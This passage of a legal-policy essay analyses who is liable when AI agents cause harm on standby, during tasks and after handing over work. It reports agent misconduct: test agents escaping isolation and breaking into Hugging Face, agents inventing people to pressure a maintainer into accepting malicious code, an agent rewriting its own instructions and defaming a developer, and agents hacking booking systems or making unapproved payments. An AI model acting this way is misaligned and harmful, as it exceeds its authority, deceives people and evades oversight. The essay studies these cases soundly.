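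The deployer's role is unusual here because the operator installed and ran OpenClaw himself, making most of the choices that a software firm makes for its customers, such as which accounts the agent had and how often it ran. OpenClaw still supplied the starting design, including a default personality file that the agent is encouraged to revise as it learns. The operator said he didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared in that file. If the agent added it, some of the responsibility moves from the person who left the agent running to whoever decided to let an agent rewrite its own instructions.

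The case against the deployer is stronger in the shop example, where a commercial firm runs the agent and decides whether it can send files to an unknown address after starting itself at night. Yao would require a person's confirmation before any act that is irreversible, affects outsiders or has serious legal or financial consequences. Shops buy these agents so that nobody has to be awake, but the firm could let routine orders to known suppliers go through and hold only anything addressed to unfamiliar recipients until morning. That would have protected the applicant with little disruption.

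The model provider is the least visible of the three. The operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. Each provider could therefore hardly have monitored the agent, and Shambaugh would have to find out whose model wrote the post before he could blame its maker. However, a provider doesn't need to see everything a customer does to train a model not to publish false accusations about a named person, or to train it to ignore hidden instructions in emails. The second kind of training could have protected the job applicant.

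For a commercial agent on standby, the deployer therefore seems the best party to consider first. The user has given no new instruction to examine, and the deployer usually designed the schedule and permissions that let the agent act. The user's share of responsibility should grow if they widened those permissions or ignored a warning. With an agent like MJ Rathbun, the user bears most of the responsibility because he also did the deployer's job.

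That conclusion does not help Shambaugh much, because the operator's identity is unknown to him. A ride-hail company knows who its drivers are and has to tell insurers when they logged on, but nobody appears to have had a similar duty to know who was running MJ Rathbun.

### On-call staff and waiting drivers

Courts are used to dealing with people who are available for work but not working. In the United States, an employer is not usually liable for an employee's accident just because the employee was on call. If a nurse causes a crash while driving her children to school with her pager on, the hospital is normally not responsible. It is more likely to be responsible if it has called her in and she crashes on the way, particularly if her job requires her to drive.

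Applied directly to agents, this rule would favour the shop and the software firm, since nobody had called the agent to work when it leaked the papers. But the rule makes sense because on-call employees have private lives, which their employers neither control nor profit from. An agent has no private life, and whatever it does on standby relies on access that somebody gave it for a purpose.

A night porter is a closer comparison. The porter may sit at the desk for hours with nothing to do, but is at work the whole time and holds the hotel's keys. If a caller tricks the porter into opening a guest's room, the hotel will struggle to argue that the porter was off duty. This can only guide a court, because an agent is not an employee. (An employer can also escape liability when an employee goes off on private business, a rule that matters more once an agent has a task.)

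The same difference affects the comparison with Period 1. Ride-hail companies could object that a driver with the app on might only be going to the supermarket, but a software firm can't make a similar objection about an agent. The firm could blame a stranger's instructions, which the agent was following when it leaked the papers, but keeping strangers from instructing the agent is part of the firm's job.

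In other ways Period 1 is a good comparison. A waiting driver and a waiting agent can both do harm before anyone asks them for anything, and someone gains from their being available. Uber gained from showing more drivers on its map, and a software firm can charge more for an agent that checks the shelves overnight. In both cases, each party can also say that someone else is responsible. The ride-hail statutes dealt with this by requiring insurance from the moment the app was on, and a legislature could require it from the moment someone switches on an agent.

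The lower limits for Period 1 are harder to apply to an agent. One justification for them is that a waiting driver's car has no passengers, but the purchasing agent has the same payment card, inbox and supplier accounts on standby as during a task. It can do as much damage, and someone is less likely to notice in time. A lower limit for standby would need a different justification, such as evidence that harm during standby is rare.

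MJ Rathbun's operator also never did anything comparable to accepting a ride, which starts Period 2 for a driver. If task insurance were much larger than standby insurance, Shambaugh's compensation could depend on whether a court read "respond to issues" as covering an attack on the person who had closed an issue.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent under test has a task from the tester, so it is not waiting. But it has no customer, and the usual division between provider, deployer and user may not exist.

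On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two independent AI safety groups, found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were among these 1,200.

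Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the main aim of the attack was to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. KQED likewise reports that their instructions told them to hack but not to break into another company's servers.

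Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, though it may have meant its own customers' data.

OpenAI had trained the models, built them into agents, run the agents and set the task, which made it provider, deployer and user at once. There was no customer to share the blame or to take on the loss by contract. Hugging Face would not have to work out which of several companies to sue.

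It would still have to show that OpenAI was careless, and METR's report provides only some of the evidence. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. They also relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and said the tools were often unreliable. More importantly for a court, they did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. Their report describes in detail what the agents did, but a negligence case would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew and which precautions they had skipped.

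Strict product liability probably would not apply, because it covers products that a business has sold, and at least one of the models in the test was internal to OpenAI. American courts also impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Running hundreds of agents trained to hack, with their safeguards off, could plausibly qualify. But courts developed that rule for physical harm, and they might not extend it to stolen data.

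### California's suit

The break-in helped prompt the bills on rogue agents described earlier. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out the safeguards its public models have when it ran the tests, ignored or missed several weeks of signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested its models under strict control.

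All of these allegations concern OpenAI's own conduct, just as the Lius' claim that Uber's app distracted drivers concerned Uber's. Bonta therefore doesn't need to show that a company is responsible for whatever its agents do. In the complaint, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

California relies on two laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights a community shares. Bonta wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation of the business practices law. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had made only 27 of those incidents public. If a court found that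 both entities committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting a violation for each person OpenAI misled would produce a much larger figure. The orders and the claim on profits probably matter more than the penalties.

The suit is a way to make a laboratory take more care. It does not ask for damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim, so it does little to settle who pays an injured outsider.

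An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But if every laboratory knew of the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, part of a coalition of states that also criticised OpenAI, blamed the company for having "so badly managed a security test".

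### When the tester and the provider are different

Other tests in 2026 divided the roles between organisations.

| Test | Who made the model | Who built the test | Who ran it | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | OpenAI, using an existing set of tasks | OpenAI | Agents accessed five customer datasets |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Mostly Anthropic | The institute | The institute | Agents targeted real people; the institute found no resulting harm |
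| Four incidents reported by Anthropic | Anthropic | An outside partner | Anthropic | Agents broke into real companies' systems |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

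The institute chose the test conditions. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking, with the permission Anthropic and OpenAI give it as a trusted tester. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if the agents could complete the task only by going out of bounds. The test had no dedicated monitoring, but the institute's general security monitoring raised an alert, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

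If the maintainer had accepted the code and the project's users had suffered losses, both organisations would have borne some responsibility. The institute admitted that its design had partly enabled the behaviour. But it had not told any agent to deceive people, and it said it had thought an explicit ban unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well without being told. The institute was relying on the provider's training, while the provider was relying on the institute to contain a model with its filters off. Ride-hail drivers had fallen into a similar gap between two insurers.

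A court might also use the institute's results to help divide the fault. All the models faced the same test, but the unauthorised actions came from nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the setting alone explained the behaviour, the two rates should have been closer. The runs were not fully independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The comparison supports assigning some of the fault to Anthropic, but it can't establish how much.

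Anthropic reached a similar view of four earlier incidents in its own tests. An outside partner had built the tests and misconfigured them, so models that were told they had no internet access were online. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, attributing them mainly to the set-up. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic still believes that properly isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and it now sets requirements for partners that run unreleased models without these safeguards.

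Period 1 offers little guidance on any of these tests. In Period 0, before a driver turns on the app, the driving has nothing to do with the ride-hail company. But a laboratory has the most control over an agent before any customer exists, and may be running it without the filters that customers get. If a legislature copied the ride-hail periods and required insurance only once a customer switched an agent on, the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen in Period 0, and the requirement would not have applied.

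## Who is responsible while the agent is carrying out a task?

When an agent causes harm while carrying out a task, a court can compare what the user asked for with what the agent did. The harmful step will usually fit one of three descriptions.

The agent may have done what the user told it to do. If the shopkeeper tells the purchasing agent to post invented complaints about a rival shop, the shopkeeper is responsible, much as if he had written them himself. The software firm may share responsibility if a careful firm would have made the agent refuse.

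The agent may instead have pursued the user's goal by means that nobody approved. The purchasing agent did this when it broke into the supplier's ordering system and cancelled another shop's order. The shopkeeper wanted milk, but he would not have chosen to get it this way.

Or the agent may have replaced its assigned goal with one of its own. Suppose a milk delivery is late and the agent, while following up on it, publishes accusations about the supplier's marriage. Nobody asked it to do that, and the accusations don't help get the milk delivered.

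Existing law most easily handles cases where a person instructs the agent to do harm, because that person chose the harm. When the agent uses means the user didn't approve, or replaces the user's goal with another, the user chose the original goal and a company built the agent, but neither chose the step that did the damage.

### Yao's four questions

Yao offers a way to tell unapproved means from a substituted goal. A court would take the harmful step and look in the interaction log for the answers to four questions:

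1. Did a person set a goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful step, as an ordinary means to an end?
3. Was the harmful step within the agent's stated abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without anyone's confirmation? Yao counts steps that are irreversible, affect outsiders, have legal consequences or fall outside the user's ordinary environment.

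If a person set a goal and the chain leads from that goal to the harm, the agent was using unapproved means. If there is no such chain, or the agent was pursuing a new final aim that nobody had proposed to the user, it had substituted a goal. The fourth answer determines whether the agent should have stopped to ask, but does not affect this classification.

When an agent uses unapproved means, Yao applies the test that separates employees from independent contractors. A firm that controls how its drivers make deliveries is their employer and is vicariously liable for their carelessness. A homeowner who hires a plumber and leaves the method to the plumber generally isn't liable if the plumber floods the flat below. Yao thinks a user who only names a goal is like the homeowner, so liability should fall on the developer or deployer, whom Yao compares to someone who gave a contractor dangerous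 tools and set no limits on their use.

Yao applies "frolic and detour", the rule for employees who leave their duties, to agents that substitute another goal for the user's. An employer is still liable if a delivery driver crashes while going two streets out of the way for a coffee, which is a detour, but not if the driver has taken the van to another town to see a friend, which is a frolic. In Yao's scheme, an agent's frolic ends the user's liability completely and makes the developer strictly liable for designing a system that could abandon the user's plan without checking.

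This would reverse the usual arguments in court. Employers normally want to show that an employee was on a frolic, but an agent's maker would want to show that the agent was still working towards the user's goal, because the maker could then defend the limits it had set. Much would depend on how broadly the court described the goal. The maker might even argue that the agent made the accusations about the supplier's marriage to pressure the supplier over a late delivery. The break-in, though more serious, would not count as a frolic, because it plainly served the goal of getting milk.

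Yao also says little about how the companies should divide their share. Yao mainly contrasts the user with the "developer", so a court would need another way to choose between the laboratory and the software firm.

### The sponsorship at Davos

In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

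Yao treats the sponsorship as an unapproved means to a goal Heyneman had set, since sponsorship is a familiar way to get into a conference. The agent made the commitment without his confirmation, even though it went beyond his instructions and had legal consequences. Yao would consider holding the developer, the toolmaker or the deployer liable if the agent could agree to payments with no spending cap, no limit on its authority and no request for approval. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to spend or sign contracts.

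That seems right, at least about the missing safeguard. A spending cap of a few hundred francs would have stopped the agent, and Heyneman would have woken up to a question about the price.

But Heyneman is the user, so any claim he has against the agent's maker starts with the terms he accepted. His loss is also hard to measure, because he wanted to attend and the €4,000 got him in.

Yao's analysis also does not settle whether the businessman could have enforced the deal. Solicitors Journal describes a 2020 case in Singapore about trades that software had made at roughly 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, most of the judges looked at the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. They could do this because the software followed fixed rules, but nobody wrote a rule that led Heyneman's agent to a sponsorship. A court would probably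 have to ask what Heyneman had authorised and what the businessman could reasonably have believed.

Companies may respond by offering a setting that turns confirmations off. Yao would increase the user's share of fault if the user understood and accepted the specific risk. But a user who lets an agent send replies automatically has not agreed to let it invent defamatory claims about a stranger, and Yao would still call that design defective. Yao admits that users may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without thinking, and that nobody has compared the framework with court decisions.

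### An employee whom nobody can sue

An employer is not liable when an employee injures someone on a frolic, such as taking the work van to see a friend, but the victim can still sue the employee. Likewise, when a plumber floods a neighbour's flat, the customer who hired the plumber is not liable, but the neighbour can still sue the plumber. Nobody can sue an AI agent, and it has no money, so a court that applied only the part of either rule that releases the employer or customer would leave the victim with no one to claim against.

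Yao makes the developer liable where the frolic rule would leave no one responsible. This may be good policy, but it does not follow from the frolic rule. The law on employees does not make a driving school strictly liable for its former pupils' private trips. The developer's liability has to come from product law, where it is uncertain in the United States. Ryan Calo told Axios that he expects courts to prefer negligence, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. American courts also often judge a product's design by asking whether a safer one was reasonably available, which raises much of the same argument about whether the developer took reasonable care.

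The frolic rule, like the one for on-call staff, depends on workers having private lives. In 2000 the law professor Margaret Jane Radin wrote that a computer, outside science fiction, would not "embark on a frolic of its own". Kolt (2025) quotes the remark in *Governing AI Agents* and notes that it predates today's agents by decades. An agent can now abandon its task, but usually not for anyone else's benefit. That is a reason to leave the loss with the businesses that built and deployed it.

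A court could instead treat a company as the agent. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports on a suit against Workday, which sells hiring software. The court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it, so Workday could be directly liable. Unlike its software, Workday has assets and can appear in court. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable.

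Some commentators prefer to compare AI agents to animals. Like an AI agent, an animal cannot be sued, so the law looks to its keeper. According to Solicitors Journal, the keeper of a domestic animal is typically liable only if at fault or aware that the animal was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal may be strictly liable. A predictable tool might resemble the domestic animal, and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions the wild one. This comparison does not depend on there being an employee, but it leaves open who the keeper is, and the shop, the software firm and the laboratory could each name one of the others.

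The UK taskforce thinks that if a shop assistant set the task, English law may make the shop vicariously liable for that employee's use of AI at work.

### Kolt's alternative

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, also starts from the law on people who act for others, but uses it as a guide for new rules rather than applying it directly to AI. He warns that a naive application would let companies and users reduce their liability by supervising their agents less, because a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, is less likely to be liable the more independently the agent works. Yao's contractor test has some of this weakness, since Heyneman's vague instruction leaves him less exposed to liability than a detailed one would have. Yao's rule on blanket authority limits that advantage.

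Kolt would assign liability by looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The relevant facts include who had the results of safety tests and who could change the agent's design or operation. In the break-in at the supplier, the laboratory probably knew most about the model's tendency to hack and could have retrained it. The software firm could have restricted the agent's tools. The shop could have done little except narrow the agent's permissions, and it probably has the least money. These criteria give a court some basis for dividing responsibility between the laboratory and the software firm, which Yao's questions do not.

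The resources test is easier to defend for deciding who should pay first. A laboratory's wealth is a weak reason to make it bear the final cost of something the software firm did.

Kolt draws on two rules in the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, to address when liability should arise. A principal is liable for an agent's harmful conduct if it was within the agent's actual authority or the principal later ratified it. The principal is also liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. The shopkeeper never authorised the break-in, but he might ratify it if he kept the milk after finding out how the agent had got it. The software firm might be careless if it chose a model that had hacked other systems in tests and then let it run unsupervised overnight.

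The rule on carelessness avoids the problem of the missing employee because it concerns what the company did, not what the agent was pursuing. But it applies only if the harm was foreseeable, and Kolt doubts that this requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. If courts kept the requirement, some victims would go without compensation, but dropping it would bring the rule close to strict liability.

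Kolt also warns that courts might hold an AI agent built specifically for, say, medical billing to a higher standard of care than a general assistant doing the same work, because the law expects more of a human agent with special skills. Large developers could then avoid making specialist agents, leaving them to smaller firms that may make less reliable ones.

Loyalty to the user would not solve this either. Kolt points out that an agent that reliably pursues one person's goals may still harm everyone else. Something like this allegedly happened at an Australian gym.

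### How far does the user's permission go?

The gym customer mentioned at the start wanted a place in a full class, and his agent allegedly got him one by hacking the system and cancelling another customer's booking. The hack directly served a goal that a person had set, so Yao's questions again point to unapproved means. The user could let the agent use his own account, but he had no right to enter closed parts of the system or cancel a stranger's booking, so he could not authorize the agent to do either.

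A customer who loses a place in a class because someone else's agent removed them from the list might not need to explain why the agent did it. Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. The class list case looks similar, but the court would still have to decide whether the maker, the deployer or the user was at fault.

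The dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is a harder case, because Perplexity's shopping agent did only what users could have done by hand. It logged into their Amazon accounts at their direction to browse and buy. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked it, finding that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had not authorised the agent's access.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the block. It found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of the hacking laws (Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides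 Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

So, at least for now, a user's agent is not automatically hacking a website just because the site objects to it. These rulings concerned hacking law and a temporary ban, and Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted that the main suit was continuing. Whether users break a site's terms by sending an agent is a separate question of contract law.

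The boundary of the shop's responsibility probably falls within the supplier's ordering system. The agent can log in with the shop's password and order milk, as the shopkeeper could, but it can't use that password to cancel another shop's order.

The appeals court's reasoning could hurt users when an agent does cross that line, because if the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also look like the one who broke in. The gym customer would presumably answer that he never intended a break-in, and the main federal hacking statute requires intent. The company that made the agent could use Perplexity's argument, so the hacking law might apply to neither of them.

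Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use an economic model to ask who should control this kind of access. If a website can refuse any agent, it can wait until users and agent makers have invested in working with its site, then block them or demand a share of the gains. Users and makers expect this, so they invest too little. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, makers spend too little on safety, because part of the harm falls on the website and on strangers. Zhang and Xu favour a right that applies only to certified agents, which would have to meet requirements such as clear authorisation, the user's power to revoke it, and records that others can audit. Their simulations support the idea but use illustrative values, so they do not show how large the benefit would be. The right would also extend only to what the account holder may already do, so it would cover Perplexity's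 shopping agent but not the one at the gym.

### How mock jurors divided the fault

American juries often decide each party's percentage of fault, whichever theory of liability the judge applies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), the source of the earlier leaked manuscript example, tested what ordinary people do with the share of fault they would like to give the AI.

They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person judged two of four invented cases, and in every case the victim lost $100,000:

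| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with AI and other software and shared the recordings. A scammer used one to trick her husband into paying a ransom. |
| Weight-loss plan | A man passed on an AI diet, with its warning to see a doctor, and added his own advice to fast. His friend, who had a kidney condition, ended up in hospital. |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which learned it and reproduced parts for other users. The publisher cancelled the book deal. |
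| Data loss | A restaurant owner gave an AI system the password to a shared server and asked it to fix his slow website. It deleted his neighbour's business records. |

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that made and ran the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

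Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants did so in about 40% of the judgments on the manuscript and 37% of those on the lost data, but in less than 16% of those on the kidnapping and less than 10% of those on the diet. The researchers had written the last two cases so that the company was not one of the causes. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data and the company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". People who thought everyday AI systems had more of a mind were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

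The three participants described earlier all began by assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Each then handled the AI's 15% differently. The last two columns show how much of the $100,000 the victim would receive after a deduction for the victim's own share.

| What the participant did with the AI's share | Victim / company / user | Both defendants can pay | User has no money, and each defendant owes only its own share |
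|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Spread it in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Moved blame to the victim and user | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame shifts to the victim or the user. How often this happened depends on how that share should be redistributed. If the company should take all of it, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is more telling, because scaling up the remaining shares is a natural response to losing one of four options. Even so, in about a quarter of these judgments the company received less blame than proportional scaling would have given it.

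The data-loss case is the most relevant to agents because it is the only one in which the AI took a damaging action using access a user had given it. Yao's questions would point towards the company, since the deletion was an unapproved means to a faster website, was irreversible and affected an outsider. The mock jurors nevertheless gave the victim an average of 41% of the fault after the AI dropped out. The researchers had designed the case so that he was partly to blame for ignoring two emails recommending backups, so the figure is weak evidence of how jurors would treat more careful victims.

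The study has other limits. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they decided alone after reading a paragraph of text, whereas a real jury hears evidence and deliberates. The same company built and ran the AI in every case, so the results cannot show how jurors would choose between a laboratory and a software firm. Every participant could blame the AI in the first round but not in the second. Real verdict forms don't offer that option, and the study had no comparison group that never had it, so we can't tell whether the first round influenced the second. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defense, might also change what jurors hear.

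In a final round, the researchers explained how the percentages would turn into money. Some participants learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability, which can apply to a company with only 1% of the fault. Only 10 of their 258 judgments changed enough to cross a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only rules without thresholds. Participants who crossed a threshold and gave a reason generally made a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money.

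Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without tempting jurors to invent fault. The victim could then collect from the company even when jurors had shifted blame to a user with no money. This would not help when jurors shifted blame only to the victim, as happened in 23 of the 97 judgments.

Treating the AI like an employee would help those victims. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that the researchers cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A court could do the same with an AI's share only if jurors were first asked on the verdict form to assign the AI one.

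## Who is responsible after the agent hands over its work or control?

An agent's mistake may harm nobody until someone else has taken over. In the shop example, the agent entered an unpaid bill against the wrong café, but the café wasn't harmed until the bookkeeper sent its name to a debt collector. The software firm will argue that the bookkeeper should have caught the error.

The strength of that argument depends on what the agent handed over. The bookkeeper received finished work, which stays the same while someone checks it. A driver taking over from a self-driving car receives control of a moving car and may have only seconds to understand what is happening. When an agent hands a job to another agent, there may be no person receiving it.

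### Finished work and *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known case about finished AI work is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in 2023. Roberto Mata was suing the airline over an injury on a flight. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real and relied on its answer. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Yao notes that the court also faulted the lawyers for defending the decisions after others questioned whether they existed.

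The ruling was about lawyers' duties to a court. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a party, so the judge had no reason to decide whether it shared the blame. The case was also easy, because looking up a decision in a legal database takes a few minutes.

For harder cases, Yao borrows the rule for professionals who rely on a specialist. A doctor may rely on a radiologist's reading of a scan, but must still use their own judgment, question anything clearly wrong and ask about anything unclear. A professional who follows an unreasonable recommendation without checking it shares the fault. The bookkeeper is in much the same position, and a careful one would compare the bill with a delivery note or ring the café before sending a name to a debt collector.

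Checking becomes less realistic when an agent produces more work than a person can review. If the month's accounts contain 400 entries and the shop pays for one hour of checking, the bookkeeper has nine seconds for each entry. A court could still expect the bookkeeper to concentrate on entries that might hurt somebody, such as debts about to go to a collector. But the shop might share the fault for a missed error, because it decided how much checking to pay for.

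### When the tool hides what the checker needs

A professional can question advice only if its weaknesses are visible. When the tool conceals them, Yao uses the law of negligent misrepresentation to return responsibility to the supplier. Under that law, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide someone else can be liable for the resulting loss if that person was justified in relying on it.

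Yao applies this to two versions of *Mata*. In one, the tool presents invented decisions as if it had retrieved them, without sources or any prompt to verify them. The developer may then be liable, because the tool's design removed the signs that would have made a lawyer check. In the other version, the tool labels the citations as unverified text and includes an instruction to look them up in a legal database. A lawyer who ignores the label and instruction bears most of the fault.

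Suppose the purchasing agent matched the unpaid bill to the café by name alone. The bookkeeper can tell that the match is a guess if the accounts show that nobody has confirmed the address, but not if the software puts the same green tick beside every entry. A "please verify" warning beside all 400 entries would be hardly any better, although the software firm would probably cite it in its defence in court. A model may also be wrong without any measurable sign of doubt, and then a link to the original bill would help more than a confidence score.

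This approach helps the café less, because negligent misrepresentation protects people who relied on the information, and the café never saw the accounts. The café would more naturally sue the bookkeeper or the shop for carelessness, and whichever it sued could then try to recover some of the money from the software firm.

### The RISE Act

In June 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. The bill would protect a developer from civil suits over an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and the main instructions that govern its behaviour, and tell professionals about its known limits and failures. A developer would lose this protection if it let the documentation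 go out of date or acted recklessly or dishonestly.

There is a reasonable case for the bill. A doctor knows the patient, can lose their licence and usually carries insurance, while a developer can't judge whether a dose suits a particular patient. The bill would also reward developers for disclosing more about their models.

However, the RISE Act would go further than the rule for prescription drugs, which Yao discusses as a comparison. A drug company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor may not have to warn the patient. That rule covers only warnings, so the patient can still claim that the drug was defective. The RISE Act would also block claims that the developer was careless in making the product. A developer that knew its model invented citations might be able to disclose the problem and leave it unfixed, unless a court considered that reckless.

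Clients could also end up with no one to claim against. If a doctor makes every reasonable check and still misses an AI error, the doctor has not been negligent, and the bill would protect the developer. The patient would bear the loss despite having chosen neither the tool nor the method of checking it.

The bill also fits agents poorly, because it assumes a professional stands between the product and the client. If a law firm's agent files a document overnight and no lawyer reads it, the developer and the firm could dispute whether a professional had "used" the product. Without a licence, the shop's bookkeeper might not count as a learned professional.

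### Britain's rules for taking over a self-driving car

When an agent hands over live control, the recipient can't put the work aside and check it later. Driving law has dealt with this problem in the most detail. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone in a position to control a vehicle but not controlling it, because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. That person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. The immunity doesn't cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so someone drunk or unlicensed could still commit an offence.

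When the person needs to take over driving, the car issues what the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls a "transition demand", which gives them a period of time to take control. Their immunity ends when that period runs out, so they can become criminally responsible for the driving even if they never took control.

The Act also covers people who do take over, but only after the car has created the situation that leads to an offence. Under its part on *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the immunity continues if the offence results from something the vehicle did earlier and the person has since driven as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. Suppose a car drifts towards a cyclist and the person takes the wheel half a second before the collision. If nobody could have avoided the cyclist by then, the person has committed no offence, even though they were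 driving when the car hit the cyclist.

This is a good model for handoffs by agents because it separates the harm already under way from anything the recipient adds. But it covers only criminal offences, not the cyclist's compensation. It is also largely untested. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation, including the authorisation of self-driving cars, in the second half of 2027.

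The Act's definition of a transition demand does not specify a number of seconds. The government has sought views on this, and Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that one proposal is to set a minimum interval.

### How long do people need to take over?

Simulator experiments suggest that any fixed period for taking back control would suit some drivers badly. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take back control at motorway speed when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and they took longer when they had been reading. A period based on the average driver would be too short for many others.

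A person can also accept control some time before being able to use it properly. *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers taking the wheel needed around 35 to 40 seconds to bring their steering under stable control. The drivers were volunteers in simulators, so the figures do not translate directly to real roads, and still less to offices. But someone who takes over an agent's half-finished negotiation with a supplier may similarly click "accept" in a second and then need ten minutes to read what the agent has already promised.

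### The American 30-second rule

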